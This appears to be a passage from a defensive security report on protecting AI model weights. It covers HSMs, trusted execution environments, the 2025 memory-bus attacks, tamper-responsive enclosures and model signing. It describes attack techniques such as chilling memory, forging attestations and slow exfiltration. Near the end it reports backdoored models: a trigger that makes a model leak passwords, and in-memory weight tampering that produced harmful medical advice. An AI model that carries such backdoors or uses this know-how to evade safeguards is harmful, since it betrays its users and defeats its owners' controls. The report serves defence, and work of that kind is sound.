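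Many HSMs in service have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST scheduled all of these certificates to move to its historical list by 22 September 2026. The move reflects the standard's age and does not mean that a particular device is flawed. After that date, US agencies may still buy and use the modules for existing systems, but not for new ones. A private owner of model weights may use modules certified under either the previous or the current standard, since the requirement binds only federal agencies and their contractors.

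### What a certificate leaves untested

Accredited laboratories test whether a module meets the standard's requirements. NIST warns that meeting them is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and leaves the operator to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A certified module may have no physical protection. NIST lists 754 active certificates, many of them for software libraries that run on ordinary computers. The list shows the vendor, module, type and date, but not the security level. The phrase "FIPS 140-3 validated" alone on a data sheet could refer to a Level 4 HSM or to a software library.

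Even a high certification level is little evidence that the commands a module accepts are secure. The IBM 4758 had a Level 4 certificate, and in *Tamper Resistance* Anderson writes that his group never worked out how to attack its hardware. But he and Mike Bond found flaws in the commands of the banking program that most owners ran on it. A programmer with access to the attached computer could get customers' PINs or secret keys by sending a particular series of these commands, without touching the module's case.

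The certificate also covers only what is inside the module's declared boundary. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used to run AI models, received a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 2. Corsec is the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain the certificate. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering but does not require the chip to erase anything. The certificate does not cover the server around the GPU, where the weights also pass through the main processor's memory.

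### What an HSM does for stored weights

An HSM usually protects weights by protecting the key that encrypts them. A server encrypts the 2 TB file with a data key, and the HSM encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the device. To load the model, the server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which decrypts it and sends it back. Someone who steals a drive, a backup tape or a whole storage rack gets ciphertext and an encrypted key, and can't use either.

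Once the HSM has released the data key, protection depends on the server, whose memory holds the key and will soon hold the readable weights too. Having the HSM decrypt the weights itself would make little difference, because they would still have to leave it to reach the processors that run the model. An HSM can check a bank customer's PIN without this problem, because it can do the whole calculation internally and return only "yes" or "no", but no ordinary HSM has the computing power to run a large model.

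A thief who controls the server may not need to attack the HSM either, because he can send the request that the server normally sends and receive the data key. Flaws in the HSM's own software can expose more than that key. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes a 2019 attack on a SafeNet HSM in which two researchers used a programming error to install their own software, which could then download all the device's secrets. Some companies sell firewalls just to shield HSMs from harmful commands.

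The owner can make misuse harder by limiting how often the HSM releases the key, requiring two people to approve a release, or releasing it only to a server that proves what software it is running. These controls restrict who receives the key, but the owner cannot use them to take it back from someone who has copied it.

### What a TEE promises

A trusted execution environment is meant to protect weights after the key has left the HSM. The processor isolates a program and encrypts its data in memory. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares hardware with others. Each can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the processor's identity and the software it has loaded. The owner of the weights can check this report before sending the key.

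Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to the GPU, where most of the computation happens. It encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU's own memory holds the weights unencrypted, but it sits in the same package as the chip, so an attacker has to get inside the package to read them there instead of tapping wires on the board.

Intel and AMD designed these systems mainly against malicious software and a cloud company's remote administrators. Their threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand, exclude many attacks by someone with tools and access to the board. One reason is that stronger protection limits how much memory a chip can cover. Intel's early SGX chips checked that protected memory was both unaltered and current, but they could protect a few hundred megabytes at most. The later server version covers hundreds of gigabytes, enough for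 a large model cut down to four bits per weight, but Intel gave up the stronger checks to reach that size. Another reason is that cloud companies already guard their buildings. Harrison and colleagues suspect similar reasoning behind most of the vulnerable products in their review, because protecting a board is expensive and manufacturers are unlikely to pay for it unless their customers require it.

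This exclusion matters more for model weights than for most data, because the attacker the owner is worried about may be the technician who replaces a failed memory module, or the data centre's operator if the model runs in another company's facility.

### The memory-bus studies of 2025

Three university studies published in the autumn of 2025 tested what an attacker with physical access can do. *Battering RAM* came from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* came from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States. All three targeted the memory bus, the set of wires between a processor and its memory modules. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are the two most recent generations of server memory.

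| Study | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Secrets exposed | Vendor reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 | Readable data from SGX enclaves; on AMD, the means to fake an attestation | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
| *WireTap* | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX attestations | Intel: outside the threat model |
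| *TEE.fail* | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; indirectly, Nvidia's GPU protection | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations, and other keys inside the TEE | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |

The equipment prices exclude most of what an attack requires. The researchers were specialists who had spent months developing their methods, and they controlled the software on the servers they attacked. A thief would need both the skill and the access. But a dishonest data centre operator might have both, and anyone repeating a published attack can skip much of the research.

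Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than stealing the contents of a single server's memory. If an owner releases the weights' decryption key only to machines with a valid attestation, an attacker who has extracted a signing key from one genuine processor can forge a report for an unprotected machine. The owner's system then accepts the signature and sends the decryption key. The same forgery undermines the H100's protection, because the user relies on the main processor's TEE to verify the connection to the GPU. The chipmaker can revoke a signing key once it learns of the theft, but a covert attacker would try to keep the theft hidden.

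The vendors' replies are consistent with their published threat models. But anyone relying on these TEEs to protect model weights has to prevent physical access to the memory bus in some other way, such as with guards, locked cages or an enclosure that detects intrusion.

### Does good architecture make tamper detection unnecessary?

Harrison and colleagues argue that engineers should begin with security architecture, meaning the arrangement of keys, encryption and identity checks among a system's chips, and then add physical tamper detection to cover what the architecture cannot. They complain that many researchers justify new tamper detectors by citing famous attacks that ordinary architecture could have stopped.

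One such case is "The Big Hack", a 2018 Bloomberg article alleging that spies had hidden chips not much bigger than a grain of rice on server boards. The article gave too little technical detail for the reviewers to analyse the alleged chip, so they examined attacks that other researchers had built to show how it might have worked. One of these altered startup software on its way to a server's management controller. If the controller had checked a digital signature before running the software, it would have rejected the altered version, regardless of the implant's size or position on the board. The same remedy applies to several voting machines in the review that ran whatever program their memory chips contained, and it might well have protected New Jersey's machines better than seals did.

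The first two generations of the Xbox suffered repeated hardware attacks, which the reviewers trace mostly to design and programming mistakes. For the Xbox One, Microsoft treated every signal from outside the main chip as suspect and kept the secrets in a separate security processor that no other part of the chip could read. The reviewers knew of no successful tampering attack on the Xbox One.

This is good evidence about where to spend money first, but weaker evidence that architecture is enough to protect model weights. The reviewers acknowledge that the failures show a lack of protection, since most of the systems had no serious defense against attacks on the board. Microsoft also had several generations of hardware to correct its mistakes, but a model's owner may not get a second attempt because the first successful theft is permanent.

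The Xbox One's attackers also had less to gain than someone stealing model weights. Microsoft left attacks on the chip itself out of its plans because they would cost more than several video games. Nobody can assume that such an attack would cost more than the weights of a leading model are worth. The reviewers accept that attacks on chips are realistic when the adversary is a state, and say that systems facing a state need defences for both the chip and the board.

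The memory-bus studies complicate the argument further, because the compromised processors already used some of the architecture that the review recommends. Intel and AMD had encrypted the memory, but without the full set of checks on what the processor reads back. Harrison and colleagues' rules call for integrity checks as well as encryption, so they could fairly call this architecture incomplete. Stronger memory protection in future processors might therefore prevent these attacks. But a customer cannot add it to a processor already in a server, and until the manufacturers add it, physical detection is more necessary for these machines.

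The reviewers found few studies of physical detection that measured how small a disturbance a realistic attack causes, or how reliably a detector would notice it amid ordinary variations in temperature and manufacturing. Developers usually test their detectors on examples they have chosen themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Harrison and colleagues still see a role for detection against the most sophisticated attempts to extract keys, such as moving a chip to a board built for studying it. Inspecting a device after delivery can't protect secrets that an attacker has already extracted, so the device has to resist the attack or detect it while it is happening.

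## How does a tamper-responsive device destroy its secrets in time?

A tamper-responsive device has to detect an attack and erase its secrets before the attacker can read them. It may have to do this after being stolen, without mains power or human help. It must also tolerate the heat, vibration and power cuts of ordinary use, because a false alarm would erase the secrets too.

### From sensor to erasure in the IBM 4758

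The IBM 4758, which is unusually well documented, was a card that plugged into a server and contained a complete small computer. According to *Tamper Resistance*, its sensing sheet, or mesh, had four overlapping zig-zag patterns of conducting lines. Cutting a line interrupted the current and joining two lines shortened its path, so either changed the resistance that a circuit monitored.

Older meshes were easier to get around. An IBM prototype from the mid-1980s was loosely wrapped in fine wire set in epoxy resin. An attacker could slowly sandblast the resin until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around the part he wanted to cut. Anderson reports that as late as 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a live, battery-powered chip in a commercial security device, the Vasco Digipass 270.

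Bypassing a small part of the mesh barely changes its resistance. Götte and Scheuermann (2022) calculate in *Can't Touch This* that short-circuiting a 5 mm square of a 100 mm square mesh changes the resistance by about 0.25%. To detect that, the circuit must resolve changes smaller than one part in 400, and temperature changes must not shift the resistance by a similar amount.

The 4758 responded to the mesh and its other sensors entirely in hardware. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, explain that software would have been too slow and unreliable. Weingart notes that an attacker who disturbs a processor's clock can make it skip instructions, possibly including the one that erases the key.

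Every 4758 left the factory with its protection on, so a battery had to power that protection during shipping. Removing the battery would not have helped a thief much, because the memory that held the keys needed the battery too.

The card kept larger items in flash memory, which holds data without power. Dyer and colleagues warn that no tamper-responsive hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash, so they encrypted the data there and kept the key in the battery-powered memory. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, add that the encrypted data can even be kept on the server's disk. The same arrangement suits model weights.

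A damaged 4758 might still run its programs, but it could no longer prove its identity because it had erased the secret it needed to do so. An owner who regularly asked the card for proof would therefore discover the attack without seeing the card. Smith and Weingart wanted this remote check because they feared that someone could open, modify and reassemble a device well enough to pass inspection by trained analysts.

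### What remains after an erasure

A memory chip can retain traces of its data for a time after it loses power. Engineers call this data remanence, and an attacker can try to prolong it.

Freezing a device is the simplest way to stop it from destroying its keys in time. Below about −20 °C, the static memory that holds the keys can retain its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it can retain them for minutes. Anderson describes how a thief could freeze a device, remove the power, cut through the mesh and move the memory chips to a test rig that powers them up again.

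Keeping a key in the same memory cells for a long time also leaves traces of it. One security module had used the same master keys for some years. When someone switched its memory back on, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. Weingart advises designers to invert or scramble stored keys regularly, so that no memory cell holds the same value for long. X-rays can burn a key into memory much faster, which is why the 4758 had a radiation sensor.

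Weingart compares three ways of erasing a key from memory. They differ in which of these attacks they withstand.

| Method | Chilled memory | Irradiated memory | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power and ground the supply pin | Contents may survive | Contents may survive | A simple circuit |
| Overwrite the contents | Works | Contents may survive | Reliable power until it finishes |
| Destroy the chip | Works | Works | A destructive mechanism, and a new chip afterwards |

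The 4758 used the first method and relied on its sensors to trigger it before the memory became too cold or absorbed too much radiation. Weingart considers only physical destruction completely reliable. Some military devices do this by keeping memory chips in steel cans that contain just enough thermite to destroy the chip without releasing gas. These devices are harder to ship safely.

Anderson warns that a product might pass a remanence test with one batch of chips and fail with chips of the same make bought a year later, because the chip's manufacturer has no reason to care about remanence. In 2005 Skorobogatov recovered data from flash memory in small processors after it had been erased several times. Encrypting weights before writing them to a solid-state drive is therefore safer than writing them in plaintext and trying to erase them later.

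### The timing condition

The device protects its secret if

detection time + erasure time < extraction time.

Detection time runs from when the attacker first disturbs a sensor until the circuit triggers. Erasure time runs from the trigger until nobody can recover the secret, so it includes any period of remanence. Extraction time runs from the first disturbance until the attacker has a readable copy.

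Suppose a thief needs 60 seconds after breaking the mesh to attach a probe and read the key. If the circuit triggers in a hundredth of a second and the memory loses its contents within a second, the key is gone about 59 seconds before he can read it. But if he has chilled the memory so that its contents last for two minutes, he gets the key even though the mesh worked, so the temperature sensor has to trigger before the memory gets that cold.

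Now suppose that the device tries to overwrite the weights instead of the key. At 5 GB a second, this takes

2,000 GB ÷ 5 GB/s = 400 seconds.

A thief who pulls out the drive after 60 seconds leaves with 1,700 GB that the device has not yet overwritten. A fraction of a model's weights may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, so this partial erasure may give little protection. Overwriting a 32-byte key at the same speed would take about six billionths of a second, so the time needed to erase a key depends almost entirely on how fast the circuit reacts and how fast the memory loses its data.

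Cryptographic erasure therefore makes the timing condition much easier to meet, and it works equally well for a larger model. It also needs very little power, which matters if the thief has unplugged the device.

Some attacks may still be too fast. Weingart discusses shaped charges, explosives that can penetrate a package at up to 25,000 feet (7.6 kilometres) a second. The blast would cross a centimetre in just over a millionth of a second and could disable the erasing circuit before it cuts the power. The attacker would then have between a few seconds and a minute to get in and reconnect the memory before its contents faded. Weingart describes this as a possible attack and gives no example of its use.

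### When erasing the key is not enough

Cryptographic erasure fails if another copy of the key survives or if the attacker can reach the weights in plaintext. Both are likely in a running server, whose memory holds the released data key and the plaintext weights. If the HSM wipes its keys in response to an attack, the plaintext weights remain in the server's memory.

The tamper response would also have to clear the server's memory. The 4758 cleared its working memory when it detected tampering, but that memory was inside the mesh. For a server running a large model, the owner would need to extend the sensors to cover the whole machine, cut its power when they trigger, and allow for the seconds during which the memory still holds data after the power is cut.

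A conventional mesh is hard to extend to AI chips because the resin around it traps heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a 5 cm square of thermally conductive resin, 5 mm thick, would limit the processor underneath to about 30 watts. An AI chip can produce up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. Batteries are another weakness. Three newer designs each try to remove some of these limits.

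### Enclosures that generate the key

A device can do without a battery if it doesn't store the key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between the conducting lines of each sensing mesh, so the capacitance between the lines (how much electric charge they hold at a given voltage) varies from one mesh to another. When the device powers on, a circuit measures the capacitances and calculates a key from them. Drilling through the mesh changes the capacitances, so the circuit can no longer produce the right key. A component used this way is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

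*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the generated key decrypts the device's other keys, which can therefore stay in ordinary memory as ciphertext. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is deciding how much change in capacitance to tolerate. The device must tolerate small changes to produce exactly the same key on hot and cold days, but the more it tolerates, the more damage an attacker can do unnoticed.

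Immler and colleagues built this idea into a cover for circuit boards, using more than 30 separate conducting lines. Götte and Scheuermann think the concept promises a very high degree of protection, even with the power off. They also say that it can cover only a limited area, leaves little room for tall components and needs expensive measuring circuits. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) likewise calls such covers promising but hard to extend to a whole system. These are other researchers' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a record of attempts to break the design.

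The approach suits a drive in transit better than a running server. While the drive is off, it holds no readable key for a thief to extract and needs no battery that could run out on the way. Once the device is on, the key must be present in its circuits. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could then read it with fine probes or a laser, unless reaching those circuits would first destroy the mesh. They also expect that generating a key from the enclosure might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. A device that checked for tampering only by regenerating the key from time to time could therefore be too slow to meet the timing condition.

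*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring these enclosures and suggests combining both approaches. The mesh would generate the key at startup and then act as an active sensor. That would restore the fast response, but the sensing would again depend on power.

### Sensing a whole server by radio

Staat and colleagues replaced the mesh with radio waves. They put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how strongly signals at 500 frequencies travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting a probe changes the result. The device compares each measurement with one taken when the case was known to be intact, and a large enough difference triggers the alarm.

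The team tested this by having a robot lower metal needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detecting needles in a working server was harder, because its fans moved and its temperature varied. The team ran one for ten days, switching its processors between idle and full load about every three hours, while the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

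Raw measurements did not always distinguish the needle from the server's normal changes, so the team recorded 300 measurements of the untouched server before the test and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. It then set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarms. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, or 97% to 99%. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, the system detected it at 90 to 108 holes, or 77% to 92%.

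These rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could have entered through another 53 holes, but the team left out nearly all of them because the signal there was too weak. Sensitivity was also poor near the walls of the case, including under the main circuit board, where an attacker might want to connect a probe. More antennas could cover some of these areas. The team did not test plastic tools carrying very thin wires, which should disturb the radio waves less.

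Speed is another weakness. One measurement took about a quarter of a second with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with the cheap chips. The prototype averaged ten measurements at a time, so a full set takes about 2.5 or 7 seconds. That may be fast enough against someone drilling through a lid, but it is slow against an attacker with a prepared tool. Staat and colleagues had not optimised the speed and expect further engineering to improve it.

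The system is useful for protecting model weights because it can cover an ordinary server, including its memory, and the owner can open the case for repairs and record a new reference afterwards. The results show that radio can detect small intrusions in a working server, but the team has not yet tested the system against an expert who knows its weaknesses.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial HSM spins a cheap, coarse mesh around the computer to make the mesh harder to attack. An attacker would have to stop the mesh or work on it while it moved. The computer inside stays still and receives power and data through a hollow shaft.

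A sensor on the mesh measures the outward acceleration caused by the rotation, which equals the radius times the square of the rotation speed. At 1,000 revolutions a minute and a radius of 10 cm, this is about 110 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, which any commercial accelerometer can detect. A person trying to rotate along with the mesh would experience similar forces, far more than a human body can tolerate, so the attacker would need a robot.

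The mesh can have gaps, as long as it sweeps over every part of the computer once per turn. Air can flow through the gaps, which largely solves the heat problem. Götte and Scheuermann expect computing power 10 to 100 times that of a conventional HSM. Staff could also stop the machine and replace a worn part, which they can't do with a core cast in resin.

Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype from ordinary circuit boards and a car accelerometer, and concluded that it already offered a useful level of security. They ran the accelerometer tests without the vertical strips of mesh that would close the sides, so those tests measured whether the device could detect braking and are not evidence about whether someone could break in. The prototype also had a known weak spot where the shaft passed through the mesh.

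The motor that turns the mesh would draw an estimated 10 watts. A large laptop battery would run it for ten hours, and a 48-hour delivery would need five to ten such batteries. The bearings also wear out. These limits make the design look more practical for a server that stays in one place than for a parcel of drives.

### Getting around the sensors

An attacker who can disable the sensors first does not have to act faster than the erasing circuit, because it no longer triggers. A maintenance engineer, for example, could disable them on one visit and extract the keys on the next. In early HSMs, the power to the key memory ran through switches on the lid. By about 2000, better products had moved the sensors and the alarm circuit into the resin with the keys and left only the parts that need servicing, such as batteries, outside. Petrie and Aarne recommend several sensors that can each trigger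 the response independently, so that disabling one is not enough.

For the spinning design, Götte and Scheuermann propose that the owner issue a cryptographic pass that lets a named technician stop one machine during a set period. The machine would hold a secret identity and erase it if anyone tampered with the machine, and the owner would check this identity after the repair. They also suggest sending independent witnesses. This procedure makes a legitimate visit harder to misuse, but someone has to carry it out for every repair.

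A dead battery normally erases the key without exposing it, because the memory loses power along with the sensors. Staat and colleagues say that even a temporary loss of power must count as tampering, since someone could have altered the sensors while they were off. If a device kept its key in permanent memory and needed power to erase it, a dead battery would leave the key in place and unguarded.

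It is hard to say how often attackers beat the best devices. Staat and colleagues knew of no public report of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM, but manufacturers tend to keep their designs secret, and a covert attacker would not disclose a success. Petrie and Aarne cannot estimate the cost per device, but they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures.

### False alarms and deliberate triggering

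Even a very low rate of false alarms becomes a problem in a large fleet. Suppose that each device has a 0.1% chance a year of erasing its key by mistake. An owner with one device would expect this once in a thousand years. An owner with 100,000 devices should expect

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a year,

or about two a week. If there is also one real attack a year, 100 of the 101 alarms are false. Staff who have replaced dozens of faulty devices may send the one that somebody attacked for repair without examining it.

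Rates this low are also hard to prove. Staat and colleagues had no false alarms at their chosen threshold, but they tested only one server for ten days. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 0.1% would require running about 3,000 devices for a year without a false alarm. The processors' temperature varied by more than 20 °C during the test, but the test did not expose the server to the cold, humidity and shocks of a delivery.

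The owner can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the device will then miss smaller intrusions. Better sensors ease this trade-off by separating attacks from ordinary disturbances more clearly. The spinning mesh may do this well. Götte and Scheuermann point out that even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at about 0.3 g, far below the 110 g that their sensor measures in normal operation.

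An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. Staat and colleagues argue that jamming their radio system gains an attacker nothing, because it triggers the erasure. That is true for a thief, but a saboteur may want the keys erased. Someone who can chill a device or cut its power for long enough could make it destroy its keys without understanding how it works. If every copy of the weights is encrypted under those keys, the owner loses the model.

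### Backup keys and graded responses

The usual safeguard against losing a key to a false alarm is to keep copies in more than one place. Götte and Scheuermann describe owners who store every secret in several HSMs at distant sites, so that a fire or a false alarm at one site does not destroy the last copy. If two devices each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm and fail independently, the chance that both do so in the same year is one in a million. The distance matters because devices in the same room can overheat together, so their failures are not independent.

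Each backup also gives a thief who has the ciphertext another target. An owner can reduce this risk with a threshold scheme, which divides a key into, say, three parts so that any two rebuild it but one alone reveals nothing. One part can then be lost or stolen without harm. But people easily undo this protection to save effort, as the banks did when they gave both parts of a master key to the maintenance engineer.

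A device can also respond in stages. Weingart distinguishes between conditions in which it should only stop working and those in which it should erase its secrets. If the supply voltage falls, as it does whenever someone switches off the power, the device should stop but keep its keys. If the temperature leaves the safe range, it should erase them. Stopping only delays the owner, so the device can have a lower threshold for stopping than for erasing.

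Götte and Scheuermann suggest acting even earlier. A device that detects a worn bearing or a weakening battery could transfer its secrets to a spare and delete its own copies before any alarm goes off. This avoids many emergency erasures, but it requires spares that are already running and a way for secrets to leave the device. An attacker who could fake the warning signs and substitute their own machine for the spare would receive the secrets, so the device has to verify the spare's identity before sending anything.

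Graded responses also take time. If a device waits ten seconds to see whether a suspicious reading returns to normal, those ten seconds add to its detection time. Waiting may be reasonable for a slow rise in temperature, which gives plenty of warning, but it is much riskier for a broken mesh, because the attacker may already be inside.

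## What can tamper evidence show about digital files and transfers?

Weights sent over a network have no case to seal, so any sign of tampering has to be in the data. Cryptography can provide a much more reliable sign than a seal. It can reveal a change to one bit of a 2 TB file, which contains 16 trillion bits. However, checking for changes can't reveal that someone copied the file, because copying doesn't alter its bits.

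### Four ways to reveal a change

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The owner computes the hash before sending the file, and the recipient computes it again on arrival. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed. But if the hash travels with the file, someone who alters the file can replace the hash too.

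A digital signature prevents this substitution. The owner publishes a public key, keeps the matching private key secret, and uses the private key to produce a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but producing a new signature requires the private key. The recipient needs to know the owner's real public key beforehand, or an attacker could supply a different public key and sign with the private key that matches it.

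Authenticated encryption hides the data and reveals changes to it. The sender and recipient share a secret key, which the sender's software uses to produce the ciphertext and a short tag. The recipient's software recalculates the tag and discards the data if the two tags differ. Encryption without a tag can let a saboteur alter weights without being able to read them, because with some ciphers, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext.

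AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so a 2 TB file must be split into at least 30 messages. The tag on each message should cover that message's position in the file. Otherwise an attacker could swap two messages and both would still pass verification.

In a hash-linked log of events, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 51. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries without breaking a link. The owner can detect both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control. Entries written since the last hash was sent remain unprotected.

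### One changed bit in two terabytes

An owner might split a 2 TB weight file into 2,000 parts of 1 GB each and send them to a data centre. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free signing tool, works in much the same way.

1. The owner's software computes a 32-byte hash of each part and lists the hashes in a file called a manifest. The hashes take up only 64,000 bytes.
2. The software signs the manifest, so one signature covers all 2,000 parts.
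3. The owner sends the parts, the manifest and the signature. On the way, one bit changes in part 1,317.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature with the owner's public key. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the manifest.
5. The software hashes each part it received and compares the results with the manifest. It finds 1,999 matches. The hash of part 1,317 is completely different, with about half of its 256 bits changed.
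6. The software rejects the model, and the owner sends part 1,317 again.

The mismatch does not show whether a saboteur or a faulty cable changed the bit, but a saboteur would struggle to hide the change. If they put the new hash in the manifest, the owner's signature would no longer match it. If they signed the new manifest themselves, the signature would not match the owner's public key. They might have more success substituting an older model that the owner had signed, which would pass unless the recipient knew which version to expect.

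This check doesn't need a trained inspector, and the chance that it misses a random change is about one in 10⁷⁷. It takes time because the software has to read the whole file. The protection it gives depends on the recipient's software refusing to load a model that fails the check, rather than just displaying a warning.

### A copy passes every check

If a thief copies all 2,000 parts, the manifest and the signature, the copy passes every step above, just as the owner's files do. The signature may help the thief sell the model, because a buyer can use it to confirm that the weights are genuine. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, describe Google's approach to verifying where models come from and state that the paper does not cover confidentiality.

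An access log can reveal copying, because it records which account read a file, when, and how much of it. If a server normally reads the weights once at startup, a second full read at 3 a.m. is suspicious. An intruder can avoid creating an unusual entry by copying the weights from memory after a normal startup, or by using an account that often reads them. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to delete entries or turn off logging.

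Hash-linking the log and sending each entry to a separate machine makes deletions visible. If the server also writes a routine entry every minute, the owner can notice when logging stops. But if a thief takes the drive out and reads it on his own computer, the server can only record that the drive disappeared. The log also shouldn't contain secrets that someone could steal. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* calls for logging each key release without logging the keys or the weights themselves.

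Traffic monitoring checks for unusual amounts of data leaving the network, so an intruder can try to avoid detection by sending the file slowly. Sending 2 TB over 100 days takes 20 GB a day, or about 230 kilobytes a second, which might not stand out on a busy server. Even at that speed, the transfer would exceed RAND's proposed hourly output cap within two seconds. The owner would also have 100 days to find the intruder in some other way and stop the transfer before it finishes.

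A decoy is a file that looks like model weights but that nobody has a reason to open, so almost any attempt to read it deserves investigation. The exceptions are reads by backup programs and virus scanners, which the owner has to account for. The owner can also put a fake password or web address in the notes stored with the decoy. If someone tries to use either one, the owner gets an alert, perhaps long after the intruder has left.

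An intruder can avoid decoys by watching which files the running model loads and copying only those. He can also check for signatures, since an unsigned file would stand out in a folder of signed models. Signing the decoy would make it more convincing, but the owner's systems might then accept it as a real model.

All these methods can miss a careful thief, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody has copied the weights. An alarm is more informative, but it often comes after the copying is finished.

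### How developers sign models

Early attempts at model signing were not widely adopted. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, let them sign uploads with keys they managed themselves. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing the keys was tedious and signing slowed uploads.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has since published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains a list of the hashes of every file in a model and a signature covering the whole list. The list can include settings and training data as well as weights. Because the signature is a separate file, developers can add one without repackaging the model.

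Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes most of the work of managing keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity with an existing account and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that only allows additions. A recipient specifies whose signature to expect, and the software checks that the signature is in the log.

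Someone who takes over a developer's account could still sign a malicious model, but the signature would appear in the log. The developer would discover it only by checking the log for signatures nobody in the company made. A developer who doesn't want a public record can run a private version of Sigstore or sign with a key kept in an HSM.

A signature is tamper-evident protection: checking it can reveal changes made to a model after signing, but it does not make the file harder to alter. Sigstore nevertheless describes signed models as "tamper resistant". If an attacker alters the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will be valid for the altered weights. Google, which helped develop the signing tool, says the tool's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the systems that trained the model. Google recommends checking signatures when a developer uploads a model, when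 someone chooses it for an application and when someone uses it as the basis for further training.

Adoption seems to be at an early stage. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check signatures on Granite models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OpenSSF format, says that Nvidia's and Google's model libraries are adopting it. Google called version 1.0 of the signing tool stable, but the listing for the later version 1.1.1 still labels it "alpha", meaning early software.

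In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the two firms tell companies to confirm where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Companies should use signatures to check that the file matches the one the developer published, and record an unsigned model's integrity as an unresolved risk.

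Checking a model's signature before testing it matters because tests can miss hidden changes. The security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, and a trigger made the altered model reveal a project's passwords and keys. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Tests that don't include the trigger may show nothing wrong, while a hash reveals any change to the published file. The signature check also has to come before loading, because some model files can run harmful code as soon as a program loads them.

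A valid signature does not show that a model is safe, because someone who plants a backdoor can sign the altered model under their own name. For open-weight models, which do not need to be kept secret, signing covers much of what users need from tamper protection. Owners of closed models also need to keep their weights secret, but signing helps only against alteration.

### Checked on disk, altered in memory

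A signature check at loading applies to the file on disk at that moment. The processor works from a copy in memory, which someone may be able to change after the check.

Eclypsium, a hardware security company, demonstrated such a change in 2026 on an Nvidia computing platform. According to Scripps News, its researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another test, a model on the compromised hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

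The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run the data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that staff use to manage a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. Baseboard management controllers may be a realistic way in, since the researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in them in the summer of 2026.

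Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent specialists who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attack fundamentally the same as others that reach memory directly. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how people configure them.

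Scripps News does not say whether Eclypsium checked the model's signature at loading. That check would not have detected the change, because the file on disk could stay intact while the copy in memory changed. The same access also lets an attacker read memory, so it might allow theft of plaintext weights, although the reported tests only changed the model's answers.

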